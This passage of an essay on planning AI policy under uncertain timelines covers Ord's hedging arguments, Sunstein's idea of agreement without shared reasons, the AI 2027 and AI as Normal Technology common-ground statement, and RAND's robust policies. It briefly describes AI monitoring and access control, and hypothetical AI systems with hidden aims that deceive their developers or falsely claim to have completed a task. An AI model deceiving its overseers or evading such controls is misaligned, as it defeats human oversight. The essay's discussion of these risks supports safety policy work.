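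For work on takeover, Forethought concludes that leverage is probably highest if AI research is automated in two to ten years, with direct workers aiming at the early part of that range and funders at the later part. For work on improving the future after a takeover has been avoided, it tentatively favours timelines of more than ten years, because people should be more likely to survive the transition if they have longer to prepare, and improvements are then less likely to be wasted. Forethought acknowledges that the opposite could be true, because today's AI learns a good deal about human values from human writing and a later kind of AI might not.

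How dangerous people think AI is can also affect where they think their work would help most, even if they agree about when it will arrive. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% may think that nearly all of that risk comes from AI arriving unusually early, and so concentrate on short timelines, while someone who puts it at 90% may think that short timelines are close to hopeless, and so focus on longer ones, where success is still possible.

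### Slow projects and the chance of being too late

Toby Ord reaches a similar conclusion about long timelines without estimating the value of the future. In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, he forecasts when there will be AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, with an 80% interval of three to a hundred years.

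With a forecast like that, Ord recommends hedging against early arrival, when the world will be least prepared, by giving short timelines somewhat more effort than their probability alone would justify. He thinks governments, universities and civil society hedge too little. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk have started to bet on short timelines, which means acting as if they were certain and neglecting longer ones.

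Ord's main example is a book, which takes about five years to have an effect, from the first plan to a year or more after publication. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 20%, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. Founding a research field or an organisation can take longer but achieve much more. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he had to ask what Dafoe meant by "AI governance", a field that now has hundreds of practitioners. Giving What We Can, which Ord co-founded in 2009 to encourage people to donate to charity, has more than 10,000 members. Both examples are successes, and a funder deciding today would have to allow for the fields and organisations that came to nothing.

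Suppose a quick project is worth 1 whenever AI arrives, while a slow one is worth nothing if AI arrives within five years. At Ord's 20% chance of arrival within five years, the slow project breaks even if it is worth 1.25 in the remaining cases. At 50%, it needs to be worth 2. These figures leave out leverage, and Ord accepts that neglect can make early work more valuable, sometimes by enough to outweigh the risk of being too late. If the quick project is worth 3 under short timelines because so few people are helping, the slow one must be worth 1.75 at 20% and 4 at 50%. A slow project with ten times the quick project's usual impact is the better choice in all four cases. One with three times the impact is better in every case except at 50% with the extra leverage.

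Ord guesses that when someone's best option before considering AI timelines would take five to ten years to pay off, it would still be the best about half the time after considering them. That seems reasonable on his own forecast. Someone who accepts the November 2026 forecasts of an automated AI researcher in 2027 should expect such options to remain the best much less often.

### The regret of finishing too late

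*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, August 2026) lists fourteen mistakes that Ord often sees. One is choosing the plan that minimises regret instead of the one that does the most good. In the interview itself, *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, Ord imagines finishing a manuscript after three and a half years and then seeing transformative AI arrive while the publisher is typesetting it. He would feel terrible, and he thinks that people who picture this moment turn down slow projects that are good bets.

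Ord's complaint is about the feeling of regret, and it doesn't apply in the same way to the formal rule of minimax regret. Suppose the book is worth 10 if it appears in time and nothing otherwise, and a quick project is worth 3 in either case. Choosing the book leads to a regret of 3 if AI comes early, and choosing the quick project leads to a regret of 7 if it comes late. Minimax regret therefore selects the book, and so does expected value, by 8 to 3 at a 20% chance of early arrival. People make the mistake Ord describes when they vividly imagine regretting the book and forget that they could also regret the quick project.

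He also warns ministers against the opposite error of treating disagreement among experts as permission to believe whichever date is convenient. He compares them to the mayor of a town near a volcano that could erupt within a year according to some experts, or in ten years or more according to others. The town needs an evacuation plan now, because it can't build defences against lava in a year. It should also start on the defences, so that it doesn't waste the time if the eruption comes late.

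### Can work for long timelines wait?

The most serious argument for concentrating on short timelines is that wrongly assuming long ones is harder to correct. If AI is coming soon, the work has to happen now, whereas work for long timelines can be done later, when people will know more about what is needed. Someone who prepares for 2028 can change plans in 2029 if AI hasn't arrived, but a person preparing for 2040 will have no time to change plans if it arrives in 2028.

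Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made a related case in a comment on Ord's essay, which Wiblin read out during the 80,000 Hours interview. Greenblatt gives a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance that it will be within five. He thinks short timelines are more neglected and more dangerous, and that people plan better for a world close to the present one. He also expects that work aimed at short timelines will mostly still be useful if AI comes later. Ord agreed with most of this but denied that it applies to everyone, since someone considering a career in government may have less useful work available this year than an established safety researcher.

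How long work can wait depends on whether its steps have to happen in sequence. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, gives the example of community building, since each group of recruits recruits the next and nobody can compress that process into the final year. Some international agreements may also have to develop in sequence. Careers also advance in steps, and many people working on AI safety are still junior and will have more influence when they are older.

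Suppose a policy adviser needs ten years to reach a senior post. If they start in 2026, they will get there in 2036, two years before Ord's median. If they wait until 2030 for better information, they will get there in 2040, two years after it.

Someone who tries in 2026 to write safety rules for the AI of 2045 has to guess how that AI will work, and someone doing the same work in 2040 would do it better. Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* compares research on such distant situations with a master's degree. Both are less urgent than work for short timelines, but the degree remains useful in many different futures, while the research has to speculate about conditions that may be quite unlike today's. The argument for waiting is therefore a good reason to put off planning the details of a distant future, but a poor reason to put off training people or building institutions that will take years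 to mature.

People gave similar advice before short timelines became common. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), the head of AI governance grants at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, suggested spending years building credibility to prepare for a period when the most important decisions about AI would be made, which would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060. Someone who took the advice in 2021 would have had five years' experience by late 2026, which would have been useful even if the period began early in that range. The essay also recommended this approach because experienced people in the field agreed on very few goals that would clearly do more good than harm.

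Political conditions may also favour later work. Delaney notes that people who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to them might do better to plan for longer timelines. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Ord says that double-digit unemployment could turn slowing AI from something politicians accept reluctantly into something that wins votes. That would make some laws easier to pass, including badly designed ones meant mainly to punish AI companies.

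### Robust projects or a robust portfolio

The town near the volcano needs two measures that together cover an early and a late eruption, but neither has to work in both cases. The invented figures for the committee of nine illustrate the same point for AI projects, assuming that neither the halting power nor the slow international treaty affects how well the other works.

| Option | Cost | Net benefit, short timelines | Net benefit, long timelines |
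|---|---|---|---|
| Halting power | 15 | +85 | −15 |
| Treaty | 15 | −15 | +60 |
| Halting power and treaty | 30 | +70 | +45 |
| Testing body | 15 | +25 | +5 |

The halting power and the treaty are robust across timelines only as a pair. The pair also does better than the testing body in both cases, even after allowing for its doubled cost, so a charity with 30 to spend should buy both. If it required every project to be robust on its own, it would reject both and end up with a worse portfolio.

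A committee that votes on one measure at a time can't do this so easily. All nine members would accept the pair as a package, since it brings a net gain whether AI comes early or late. If they vote on each measure separately, everyone who puts short timelines below 80% supports the treaty, which gives it eight votes. The halting power gets five and misses a two-thirds majority. The committee would pass only the treaty and lose 15 if AI came soon. Voting on the package might solve this, but the four members who oppose the halting power would prefer the treaty alone and try to split the package. Robust individual projects therefore matter more to legislatures than to funders.

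Wiblin summarises Ord's view as that governments and the safety community should make sure somebody is working on each plausible period, but individuals don't each have to prepare for all of them. People with the same forecast can therefore specialise in different periods. Someone already inside an AI company can change its practices within months, while a student probably can't and may do more good by training for a post that matters in 2036.

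Specialisation works only if somebody checks how effort is divided overall. If everyone uses the same leverage estimate and picks the same period, the best opportunities there will be taken first, later arrivals will achieve less, and nobody will work on the other periods. It isn't clear whether this has happened. Ord's Forethought essay suggests that people working on AI risk give too little effort to projects that need five years or more, but he concedes that the full portfolio is hard to see. Multiplier says the field's current division of effort may not be far from what leverage estimates would support. To settle this, someone would have to count the people and money going to projects, grouped by when each project is likely to produce results.

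A balanced portfolio also can't repair every kind of damage. Ord worries about safety groups that give up their principles to please whichever companies are in the lead. Another example is a false alarm, because the loss of credibility would hurt a treaty campaign even if different people had raised the alarm. Specialists can ignore timelines on which their project is useless, but they should consider those on which it harms others.

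### Safety measures that are ready at any time

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, faces the same choice between safety methods that have strong theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time and rougher methods that it can use sooner. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain that the company leans toward the rougher methods because powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, though they are highly uncertain about timelines. The paper covers AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

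They call their approach "anytime", meaning the company could put its safety measures in place quickly whenever it needed to. They therefore concentrate on measures that fit easily into how developers already train and run AI. One is monitoring, in which a cheap system checks everything a model does and passes the most suspicious cases to a more thorough and expensive review. Another is access control, in which developers limit what the model can reach, as they would for an employee who might be untrustworthy.

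This work looks robust across timelines because it doesn't depend on a date, but it does depend on AI continuing to develop in roughly the present way, through more computing power, more data and better algorithms for learning and search. Shah and colleagues consider two ways that could change. If progress within the present approach becomes very slow, much of their research becomes less relevant, but the danger it was meant to address also recedes. If a different approach replaces the present one, they will have to fundamentally rethink many of their plans.

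The longer human-level AI takes to arrive, the more likely it is that current methods of building AI will be replaced. Shah and colleagues assume that these methods will continue, and support this mainly with evidence about the five years to 2030, though they expect it to hold for longer. Their safety measures are a good hedge against early arrival, and would still work in 2040 if AI were built in the same way. Somebody also has to explore other methods in case it isn't. Ord's example is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is trying to develop AI with stronger safety guarantees. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Wiblin remarked that this project would probably look a little irrelevant if automated research succeeded at Anthropic in 2027. Ord replied that if governments agreed to delay superintelligence, they would need a safer way to build it, and researchers would need to have started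 work on that years earlier.

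## A joint statement by forecasters who expect different futures

The committee of nine voted unanimously for the testing body, though some members were thinking of a crisis in 2027 and others of one in the 2040s. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein studied similar agreements among judges. *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (Sunstein, 1994) argues that judges who disagree about liberty, equality and the purpose of punishment can still decide cases because they often agree on a result and a narrow reason for it, and leave the deeper questions alone. Similarly, many citizens want the law to protect endangered species, some because they think people have duties to nature, some because they want stable ecosystems, and some because an obscure species might yield a medicine.

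### Agreeing on a decision but not on the reasons

People can share a general principle and disagree about what it requires, as supporters of racial equality do about affirmative action. They can share a more specific rule, such as allowing restrictions on speech only when it creates a clear and present danger, and disagree about the philosophy behind it and whether it protects a particular speech by the Ku Klux Klan. They can also agree on a particular outcome, which interests Sunstein most because judges have to decide who wins.

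Agreement on abstract phrases is also useful. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) argues that phrases such as "freedom of speech" are crucial to writing constitutions. Legislators have often managed to create large regulatory agencies only because they agreed that rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and left others to decide what those words meant. In AI policy, "companies should be open about risks" is a principle of this sort. A law requiring every developer above a certain size to publish its test results within thirty days is an outcome, and it gives people much more to disagree about.

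One of Sunstein's examples is the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for criminal punishment. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members disagreed about the ranking. Others wanted sentences that deterred crime at a reasonable cost, but nobody had evidence linking small changes in a sentence to how much crime it prevented. The commission gave up on both theories and based its guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences.

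Sunstein thinks such agreements make defeat easier to bear. The losers "lose a decision, but not the world", because nobody has ruled out their theory and they may win next time. Busy people can also reach a decision without settling a philosophical argument, and can change the rule later as facts and opinions change. But the decision can still be wrong. Sunstein concedes that the commission may have copied past judges' ignorance or prejudice into its guidelines.

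### An attempt to unite AI researchers in 2021

In 2021 two AI policy researchers suggested that Sunstein's idea could help their divided field. Some of their colleagues worried about harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions and intrusive surveillance, while others worried about much more powerful AI that might come decades later. The two researchers thought people exaggerated the split. They feared that if the quarrel continued, policymakers would see interest groups competing for attention instead of a body of experts with a coherent programme.

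They supported this with three historical examples. In 2003, a public dispute between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a caricature of the field. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California to set shared standards for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. Their openness is said to have helped politicians discuss the technology sensibly. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists worked together against missile defences. They kept to a few concrete goals, persuaded American officials and stayed in touch with Soviet scientists, which helped make the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 possible.

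Three chosen cases can't show how often cooperation succeeds, and the researchers claim only that division "may have contributed" to nanotechnology's troubles. The missile-defence case is also a poor example of people agreeing on a policy while disagreeing about the reasons, because those scientists shared a theory of nuclear deterrence and spread it to officials.

The researchers argued that an incompletely theorized agreement makes sense when nobody is likely to resolve the underlying disagreement soon and a shared practical problem can't wait. They suggested that both camps might agree on norms for publishing research that others could misuse, limits on military AI, action against AI-generated disinformation, and protection from AI that steers people's behaviour, among other measures. One camp would support this protection because companies already manipulate their customers, and the other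 because a future regime might use AI to keep its values in force for ever.

The two researchers also admitted several weaknesses in such agreements. Nobody has worked out where an agreement stops applying, so it may fail suddenly as AI changes. It may also end a debate too early, when more discussion would have led both camps to a better policy. Calling for an agreement assumes that the problem is urgent, which some people will dispute. People who draft one carelessly may settle on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which hides the disagreement and commits nobody to anything. The researchers advised tying every agreement to a concrete policy.

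### A workshop that failed to find a quarrel

The scenario *AI 2027* and the essay *AI as Normal Technology* appeared within two weeks of each other in April 2025. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay, which is by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University. Many readers placed the two accounts of AI's future at opposite ends of a spectrum. As MacKenzie announced in *Live Debate*, the group Americans for Responsible Innovation arranged an online debate for that May between Kapoor and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*.

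In July, Kapoor met Thomas Larsen, another author of *AI 2027*, at a two-day workshop run by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini also attended. They looked for questions about the next few years on which they strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the two sides agreed on, and the others revised it until they thought it represented their views. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it in Asterisk magazine on 12 November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Daniel Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen signed it for the *AI 2027* side.

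About half of the statement is forecasts. The signatories thought AI might outscore human experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none of them would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. They thought AI would matter at least as much as the internet. They thought "strong AGI" would probably not arrive before 2029, and defined it as AI that learns, adapts, works alone and cooperates at least as well as the best people, and does virtually everything people can do, faster and more cheaply.

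Narayanan and Kapoor could sign this easily, because they don't expect strong AGI any time soon. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed "only barely". Their median forecasts for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035 respectively, and they expected AI to behave much like other technologies until shortly before then. The two sides therefore agreed about the near future partly because of when they held the workshop. If the *AI 2027* forecasts moved a few years earlier, the two sides would no longer agree about it.

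### Why the two worldviews are hard to combine

*AI 2027* expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade. In its account, the crucial moment is when AI automates AI research. Progress then speeds up dramatically and leads to superintelligence, which matters more than any earlier technology. The paper points out that leading companies plan to pursue this path, though it is less sure than the companies that this will happen by 2027 or 2028.

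Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. After researchers develop a new capability, somebody has to turn it into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to change around it. In a July 2026 lecture, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan says this last stage takes decades and has hardly begun. Factory owners first tried swapping their steam engines for electric generators, which didn't help much. It took them forty years to learn how to reorganise the whole factory around the assembly line. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI could eventually automate most cognitive tasks, but they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next fifty years.

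Many writers have looked for a position halfway between the two. In a September 2025 guide for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor warn that this is surprisingly hard. Each worldview has its own assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence, which support one another, so someone who combines pieces of both may contradict themselves. The *AI 2027* authors, for example, fault Narayanan and Kapoor for not describing the world of 2035 or 2045 in detail. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such scenarios are only worth writing if one already accepts the *AI 2027* worldview.

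Another example is recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, considers it a central disagreement and was surprised that *AI as Normal Technology* barely mentions it. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote little about it because they think the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the technology, so better AI designs can't remove them.

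But they overstate the difficulty. They write in their own guide that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, so a person can coherently accept one and reject the other. The journalist Derek Thompson, for example, agrees that AI will affect jobs slowly but thinks its dangers may justify stopping companies from releasing some products. Alexander expects superhuman AI to exist before many firms have adopted human-level AI. Both positions are intermediate and coherent.

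Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that common ground on policy matters more than agreement about the future. They argue that if governments can't manage the relatively easy measures both sides support, there is little hope for the radical ones sought by people worried about imminent superintelligence.

### Shared policies and separate reasons

For most of the policies in Asterisk, the signatories give a joint explanation, but their worldviews supply different reasons for each one.

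All the forecasters say that researchers haven't solved alignment, the problem of training AI to behave as people want and expect. They want more work on reading an AI's written reasoning, examining its internal workings and supervising systems that people find hard to check. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen think this research is extremely important because they expect every other safeguard to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor think it's helpful but expect other controls to manage the effects of AI once people are using it.

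Both sides agree that AI must not have independent control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions. *AI 2027* warns that a system with hidden aims could use that power against people. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they want many of the limits on its power to be outside the system, where it can't remove them by improving itself. Both sides also worry about unreliability, since an AI that can't find its way around an airline's website and then lies about having booked the ticket shouldn't be running a power station.

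They want the law to make leading developers disclose their safety measures, and they want independent auditors to test systems during training and at the end of it. They also call for stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal protection for outside researchers who look for flaws. An auditor or a worried employee may be the only person able to warn the public if the most dangerous advances happen inside a company before it releases anything, as in *AI 2027*. If most of the harm comes later, when people use AI, hospitals, banks and local governments will need to know what the systems can do in order to defend themselves. Both arguments support the same disclosure rules, though what happens during training matters more in the first.

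Both sides want governments to employ people who understand AI well enough to test it and follow its development. Kokotajlo and his co-authors think such people could notice that a company was close to automating its own research. Narayanan and Kapoor think governments have to react quickly because nobody can predict AI's social effects even three to five years ahead. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which it mostly hasn't, while few foresaw the mental health problems that some users of flattering chatbots have developed.

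The last shared policy is to watch for a company hiding an "intelligence explosion", a burst of very rapid progress driven by automated research. *AI 2027* forecasts such a burst. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to stall for lack of real-world data, but they acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement would make an error more likely. For them, watching is a low-effort precaution in case they are wrong. Secrecy would also make oversight harder even if progress stayed slow.

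This list is more specific than a promise of responsible development, but a legislature couldn't pass it as it stands. The signatories don't say which developers the rules would cover, who would pay the auditors or what would happen to a company that failed an audit. Sunstein would recognise this as agreement on a principle that leaves the hardest decisions to others. Other attempts are even further from legislation. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, argue that humanity needs a way of living with AI that lets people keep meaningful control of their lives, and enough international stability to build it. People on every side could accept both aims and still disagree about every bill.

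### Where the agreement stops

The signatories' list included something like the testing body but nothing like the halting power, which is what the committee's votes would suggest.

They also disagree about how much depends on alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their September 2025 guide that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this doesn't seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. In the July 2026 lecture, Narayanan said that a future in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire staff would be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy even if the AI behaved well, as some people hope alignment will ensure. He told people who accept that future as inevitable that they seemed to be "against safety, not for safety".

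The *AI 2027* forecasters say in a footnote that it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI one day, once it is rigorously proven to be aligned or adequately controlled. Both sides would forbid handing over these decisions today, but they may disagree once a developer claims to have that proof. This is the hidden boundary the two researchers warned about in 2021.

The other large disagreement is about restricting access to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor replied to Thompson in May 2026 in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal process of government. The halting power would meet at least the first two criteria. A body that tests AI and publishes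 the results would meet none of them, as long as it couldn't block a release.

Their main objection is that restrictions gain little time. Governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. They argue that AI has no similar bottleneck and that openly available models are only months behind the best private ones. To stop dangerous abilities from spreading, a government would need to control which models companies release, and eventually what researchers may publish.

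Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and recovering from attacks. When the internet produced new kinds of crime, nobody restricted access to computers. Instead, companies paid people to report flaws, improved their browsers and automated their testing. For years, anyone has been able to download free software that finds security flaws far faster than a person can, and it has mostly helped defenders. Governments could now pay for similar testing of hospitals and power grids, and could screen orders for synthetic DNA more carefully. Both measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor don't reject all restrictions. They describe American controls on chip exports as modest, and say that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

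The essay is persuasive about people who misuse AI, but it does much less to answer Kokotajlo's fear that people will lose control of AI itself. Screening DNA orders wouldn't help much if an automated research system inside a company were deceiving its developers. Narayanan and Kapoor consider a delay of a few months too small a benefit to justify a heavy burden, but someone who expects automated researchers to make years of progress in a single year might consider those months the most valuable in history.

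### A forecast for 2029 that failed in 2026

The signatories also expected that AI would still be unable in early 2029 to discover new science independently. If mathematics counts as science, they were wrong within ten months. Quanta Magazine reported on 8 September 2026 that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up".

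The signatories didn't define "science" or "independently", so a defender of the forecast could say that people chose these problems, or that "science" means experiments. But the signatories were describing a world that would look basically the same in 2029 as in 2025, and hardly anyone in 2025 would have expected that world to include the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that AI produced in November 2026.

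AI agents struggled in a recent test of research that can't be checked automatically. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the original researchers rejected both of the papers they wrote. In a companion essay, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan report that the agents gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and left more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent. When automated reviews pointed out flaws, the agents added caveats instead of trying something new.

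Two papers are a tiny sample, and the judges knew that AI had written what they were reading. A reader of the essay also pointed out that the software directing the agents may have caused some of the failures, so the same model might do well with better software. The study appeared in August, before the Navier–Stokes proof. It is reasonable evidence that AI agents in mid-2026 were poor at deciding what to investigate, but weak evidence of how long that will last.

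The mathematics is harder to reconcile with part of a lecture Narayanan gave two months before the Navier–Stokes result. He called creativity the clearest example of a task that nobody can verify, and said that AI seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great discoveries, except possibly in narrow areas of mathematics. But a computer can check a proof even if nobody can measure the creativity that went into finding it. AI may therefore learn to do a good deal of creative work in any field where the final result can be checked.

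By November 2026 the forecasters no longer shared their earlier forecast. Kokotajlo and Lifland now thought that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive during 2027, which is hard to reconcile with a world that still looks normal in early 2029. Narayanan and Kapoor had less reason to change their minds. They had written in September 2025 that no single breakthrough should make people more sceptical of their view, since they expect AI to change society slowly even if its abilities grow fast. The mathematical results therefore can't test their view. They accept that evidence of recursive self-improvement could, and METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic may be an early sign of such improvement.

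*AI 2027* has a mixed record. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI had progressed at 70–90% of the speed in their scenario. But China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described, and their largest error was about how much public attention AI would get. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise found Kokotajlo's well-known 2021 predictions eerily accurate about the technology but mostly wrong about its social effects. The record so far suggests trusting Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues more on what AI will be able to do than on how people and governments will respond.

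### Did the policies depend on the forecast?

Most of the shared policies still make sense despite the failed forecast, because none of the arguments for them depended on AI being bad at science until 2029. Governments need experts who can test AI whether or not it can prove theorems. Audits and protection for whistleblowers are also needed either way, and if anything they became more urgent in 2026. In 2025, watching for a secret intelligence explosion seemed like a precaution against a remote danger, at least to Narayanan and Kapoor. A year later it had become a practical question about what was happening inside particular companies. METR's work at Anthropic was the kind of outside scrutiny the signatories had asked for, though it covered only one company.

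The joint forecast's failure means there is less time to prepare than it implied. In November 2025, a government that believed the forecast could expect to have at least three years to hire experts and train auditors. If the November 2026 forecasts are right, it would have about one year.

One item in the statement depends much more on the future looking normal. The signatories agreed that it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, because people benefit from it and learn about its risks by using it. They also expected that, before strong AGI, workers could usually switch to other tasks when AI took over theirs. If strong AGI came in 2028, rapid adoption might leave many firms and public services relying on systems that nobody could safely control. The *AI 2027* authors would then have good reason to withdraw their support, while Narayanan and Kapoor could keep favouring adoption.

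### What the two sides did next

Neither side has publicly abandoned the shared policies, but each has spent 2026 mostly on its own programme. The AI Futures Project, where Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen work, released its plan *AI 2040: Plan A* in July and tentative proposals for regulating American AI companies in August. Its forecasting model can now estimate the effects of limiting the computing power available for AI development, a much stronger measure than anything in the joint statement. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued for resilience and run experiments on what AI agents can do. None of the *AI 2027* authors took part in the first study, but Narayanan and Kapoor say they want "adversarial collaborators", people who expect different results, on the core team for future ones.

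In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete federal action on transparency, audits or protection for safety researchers, despite the agreement between the two camps. Some states had begun to pass transparency laws, but the closest thing to federal action they cited was a letter in which members of Congress recommended better coordination on cyber risks. Half a year is a short time to pass a law. Still, the five experts had no power to legislate, and their statement gave members of Congress no new reason to put AI ahead of other business.

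Narayanan and Kapoor think the way American government works makes extraordinary measures tempting even when ordinary ones would work better. A president can restrict an AI company almost alone, while building resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies to cooperate. Decades of added procedures have also given more people the chance to block a measure.

In the committee's invented figures, this can change which project ranks higher. With four independent veto points, the testing body had the higher expected net benefit, at 7.5. But if a president could create the halting power by order, and had a 60% chance of agreeing, the halting power would rank higher, at 10.1, despite being more divisive. An order is also easier to undo, as happened with President Biden's order on safety tests. That risk matters less to someone who expects the crisis in 2027 than to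 someone who expects it in 2040.

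## Two studies that sorted policies by how well they fit different AI futures

The forecasters who signed the Asterisk statement found their shared policies by revising a draft until everyone accepted it. In 2026, researchers at RAND and at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank that advises European officials, looked for such policies more systematically. Each group considered several ways AI might develop and tried to find policies that would be worth having in all of them.

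Sarma and colleagues at RAND define AGI as AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people in a wide range of fields. They had language models draft most of their report, then checked and revised it themselves.

### The cost of preparing too much or too little

Sarma and colleagues don't back any single forecast. They argue that officials should plan thoroughly for the arrival of AGI, as they should for a war over Taiwan, even if it seems unlikely. Their argument leaves open how much preparation is worth funding.

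People who want to prepare for short timelines argue that preparing too late would be much worse than preparing too early. If transformative AI arrived in the early 2030s and nobody had prepared, companies might release dangerous systems without safeguards, and governments might pass confused regulations. If it didn't arrive until 2050, a government that had started in the 2020s would only have paid early for technical staff, tests and monitoring that it could use anyway.

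Their opponents reply that preparation can do harm that is hard to see. Large companies can afford to comply with complicated rules more easily than start-ups can, which may leave a few companies in control. Restrictions may also stop people from using AI for defence or discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost that way. The lopsided-cost argument also has no natural stopping point, because someone can defend any extra precaution by pointing to a possible catastrophe.

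The two sides seem to have different policies in mind. The first argument fits something like the committee's testing body, which is worth having even if timelines are long. The second fits something like the halting power, which does more harm than good if the alarm proves false. Sarma and colleagues also take neither side, and recommend looking for actions that do reasonably well in many plausible futures.

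### Robust and timeline-contingent policies

They call an investment robust if it is worth making whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through methods quite unlike today's. Their examples for governments are technical expertise, the ability to test AI systems, ways of tracking what AI can do, and forums for international coordination. They suggest that AI companies invest in safety research and that research funders invest in better ways to forecast and measure progress. Most of these build general abilities that don't depend on one design of AI, so they should still be useful if the design changes.

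Strict safety requirements in the near future are timeline-contingent, because they make sense only if AGI is coming soon. Waiting to see how AI affects jobs before helping workers is also timeline-contingent, because it assumes that AGI is coming later. Postponing a decision therefore also relies on an assumption about when AGI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues want officials to state these assumptions openly and review them as evidence accumulates.

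American politicians have started to look for similar measures. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) describes a January meeting where Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu discussed "no-regrets" actions on AI with experts from RAND and elsewhere. The name is misleading if "regret" is meant in its technical sense. The committee's testing body would presumably count as a no-regrets action, yet choosing it carries a regret of 60 under short timelines because the halting power would do much more good.

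People can also disagree about a policy that is robust across timelines. Sarma and colleagues say that governments should support AI research, computing infrastructure and training continuously, whenever they expect human-level AI, because these take years to produce results. But Sarma and colleagues also assume that the United States should keep its lead in AI. Someone who fears that people will lose control of AI might oppose speeding up its development, and more strongly the sooner they expect human-level AI.

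### Robust policies that arrive too late

The earliest date in RAND's definition of a robust investment is 2030. Some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years of early 2026, and Sarma and colleagues admit that if those leaders are right, much of the preparation they recommend might come too late. They see this as a reason to begin immediately, starting with whatever officials can do quickly. They add that no single reading of the evidence supports their whole agenda, and they defend it as a portfolio.

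This admission matters more now that Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027. If work on a testing body began in December 2026 and took three years, the body would open just before 2030 and pass RAND's test, but building it would mean betting that no crisis will come sooner. Almost any project that takes time to build is timeline-contingent in this sense, and officials can judge it better if its sponsors say when it will start to work.

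### What should prompt each kind of policy

Sarma and colleagues tie safety measures to changes in AI's abilities because a model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy it yet. Officials therefore need access to AI systems before companies release them. They also want security planners to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared would be much worse than building the tests too early.

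A model's abilities alone don't show how dangerous it is. Following Narayanan and Kapoor, they note that practical obstacles may stop an attacker from using those abilities. For example, a test might show that a model gives accurate laboratory instructions, but a novice might still fail to carry them out.

Wages, unemployment and productivity are measurable, so governments can use them to guide economic policy. But waiting to see effects before acting is safe only if the disruption takes years or the government has already prepared for it. Funding unemployment insurance, adding places on retraining courses and creating benefits that workers keep when they change jobs all take years of legislation and administration. Retraining might also not help much if AI suddenly automated a wide range of office work, since comparable new jobs might not appear in time.

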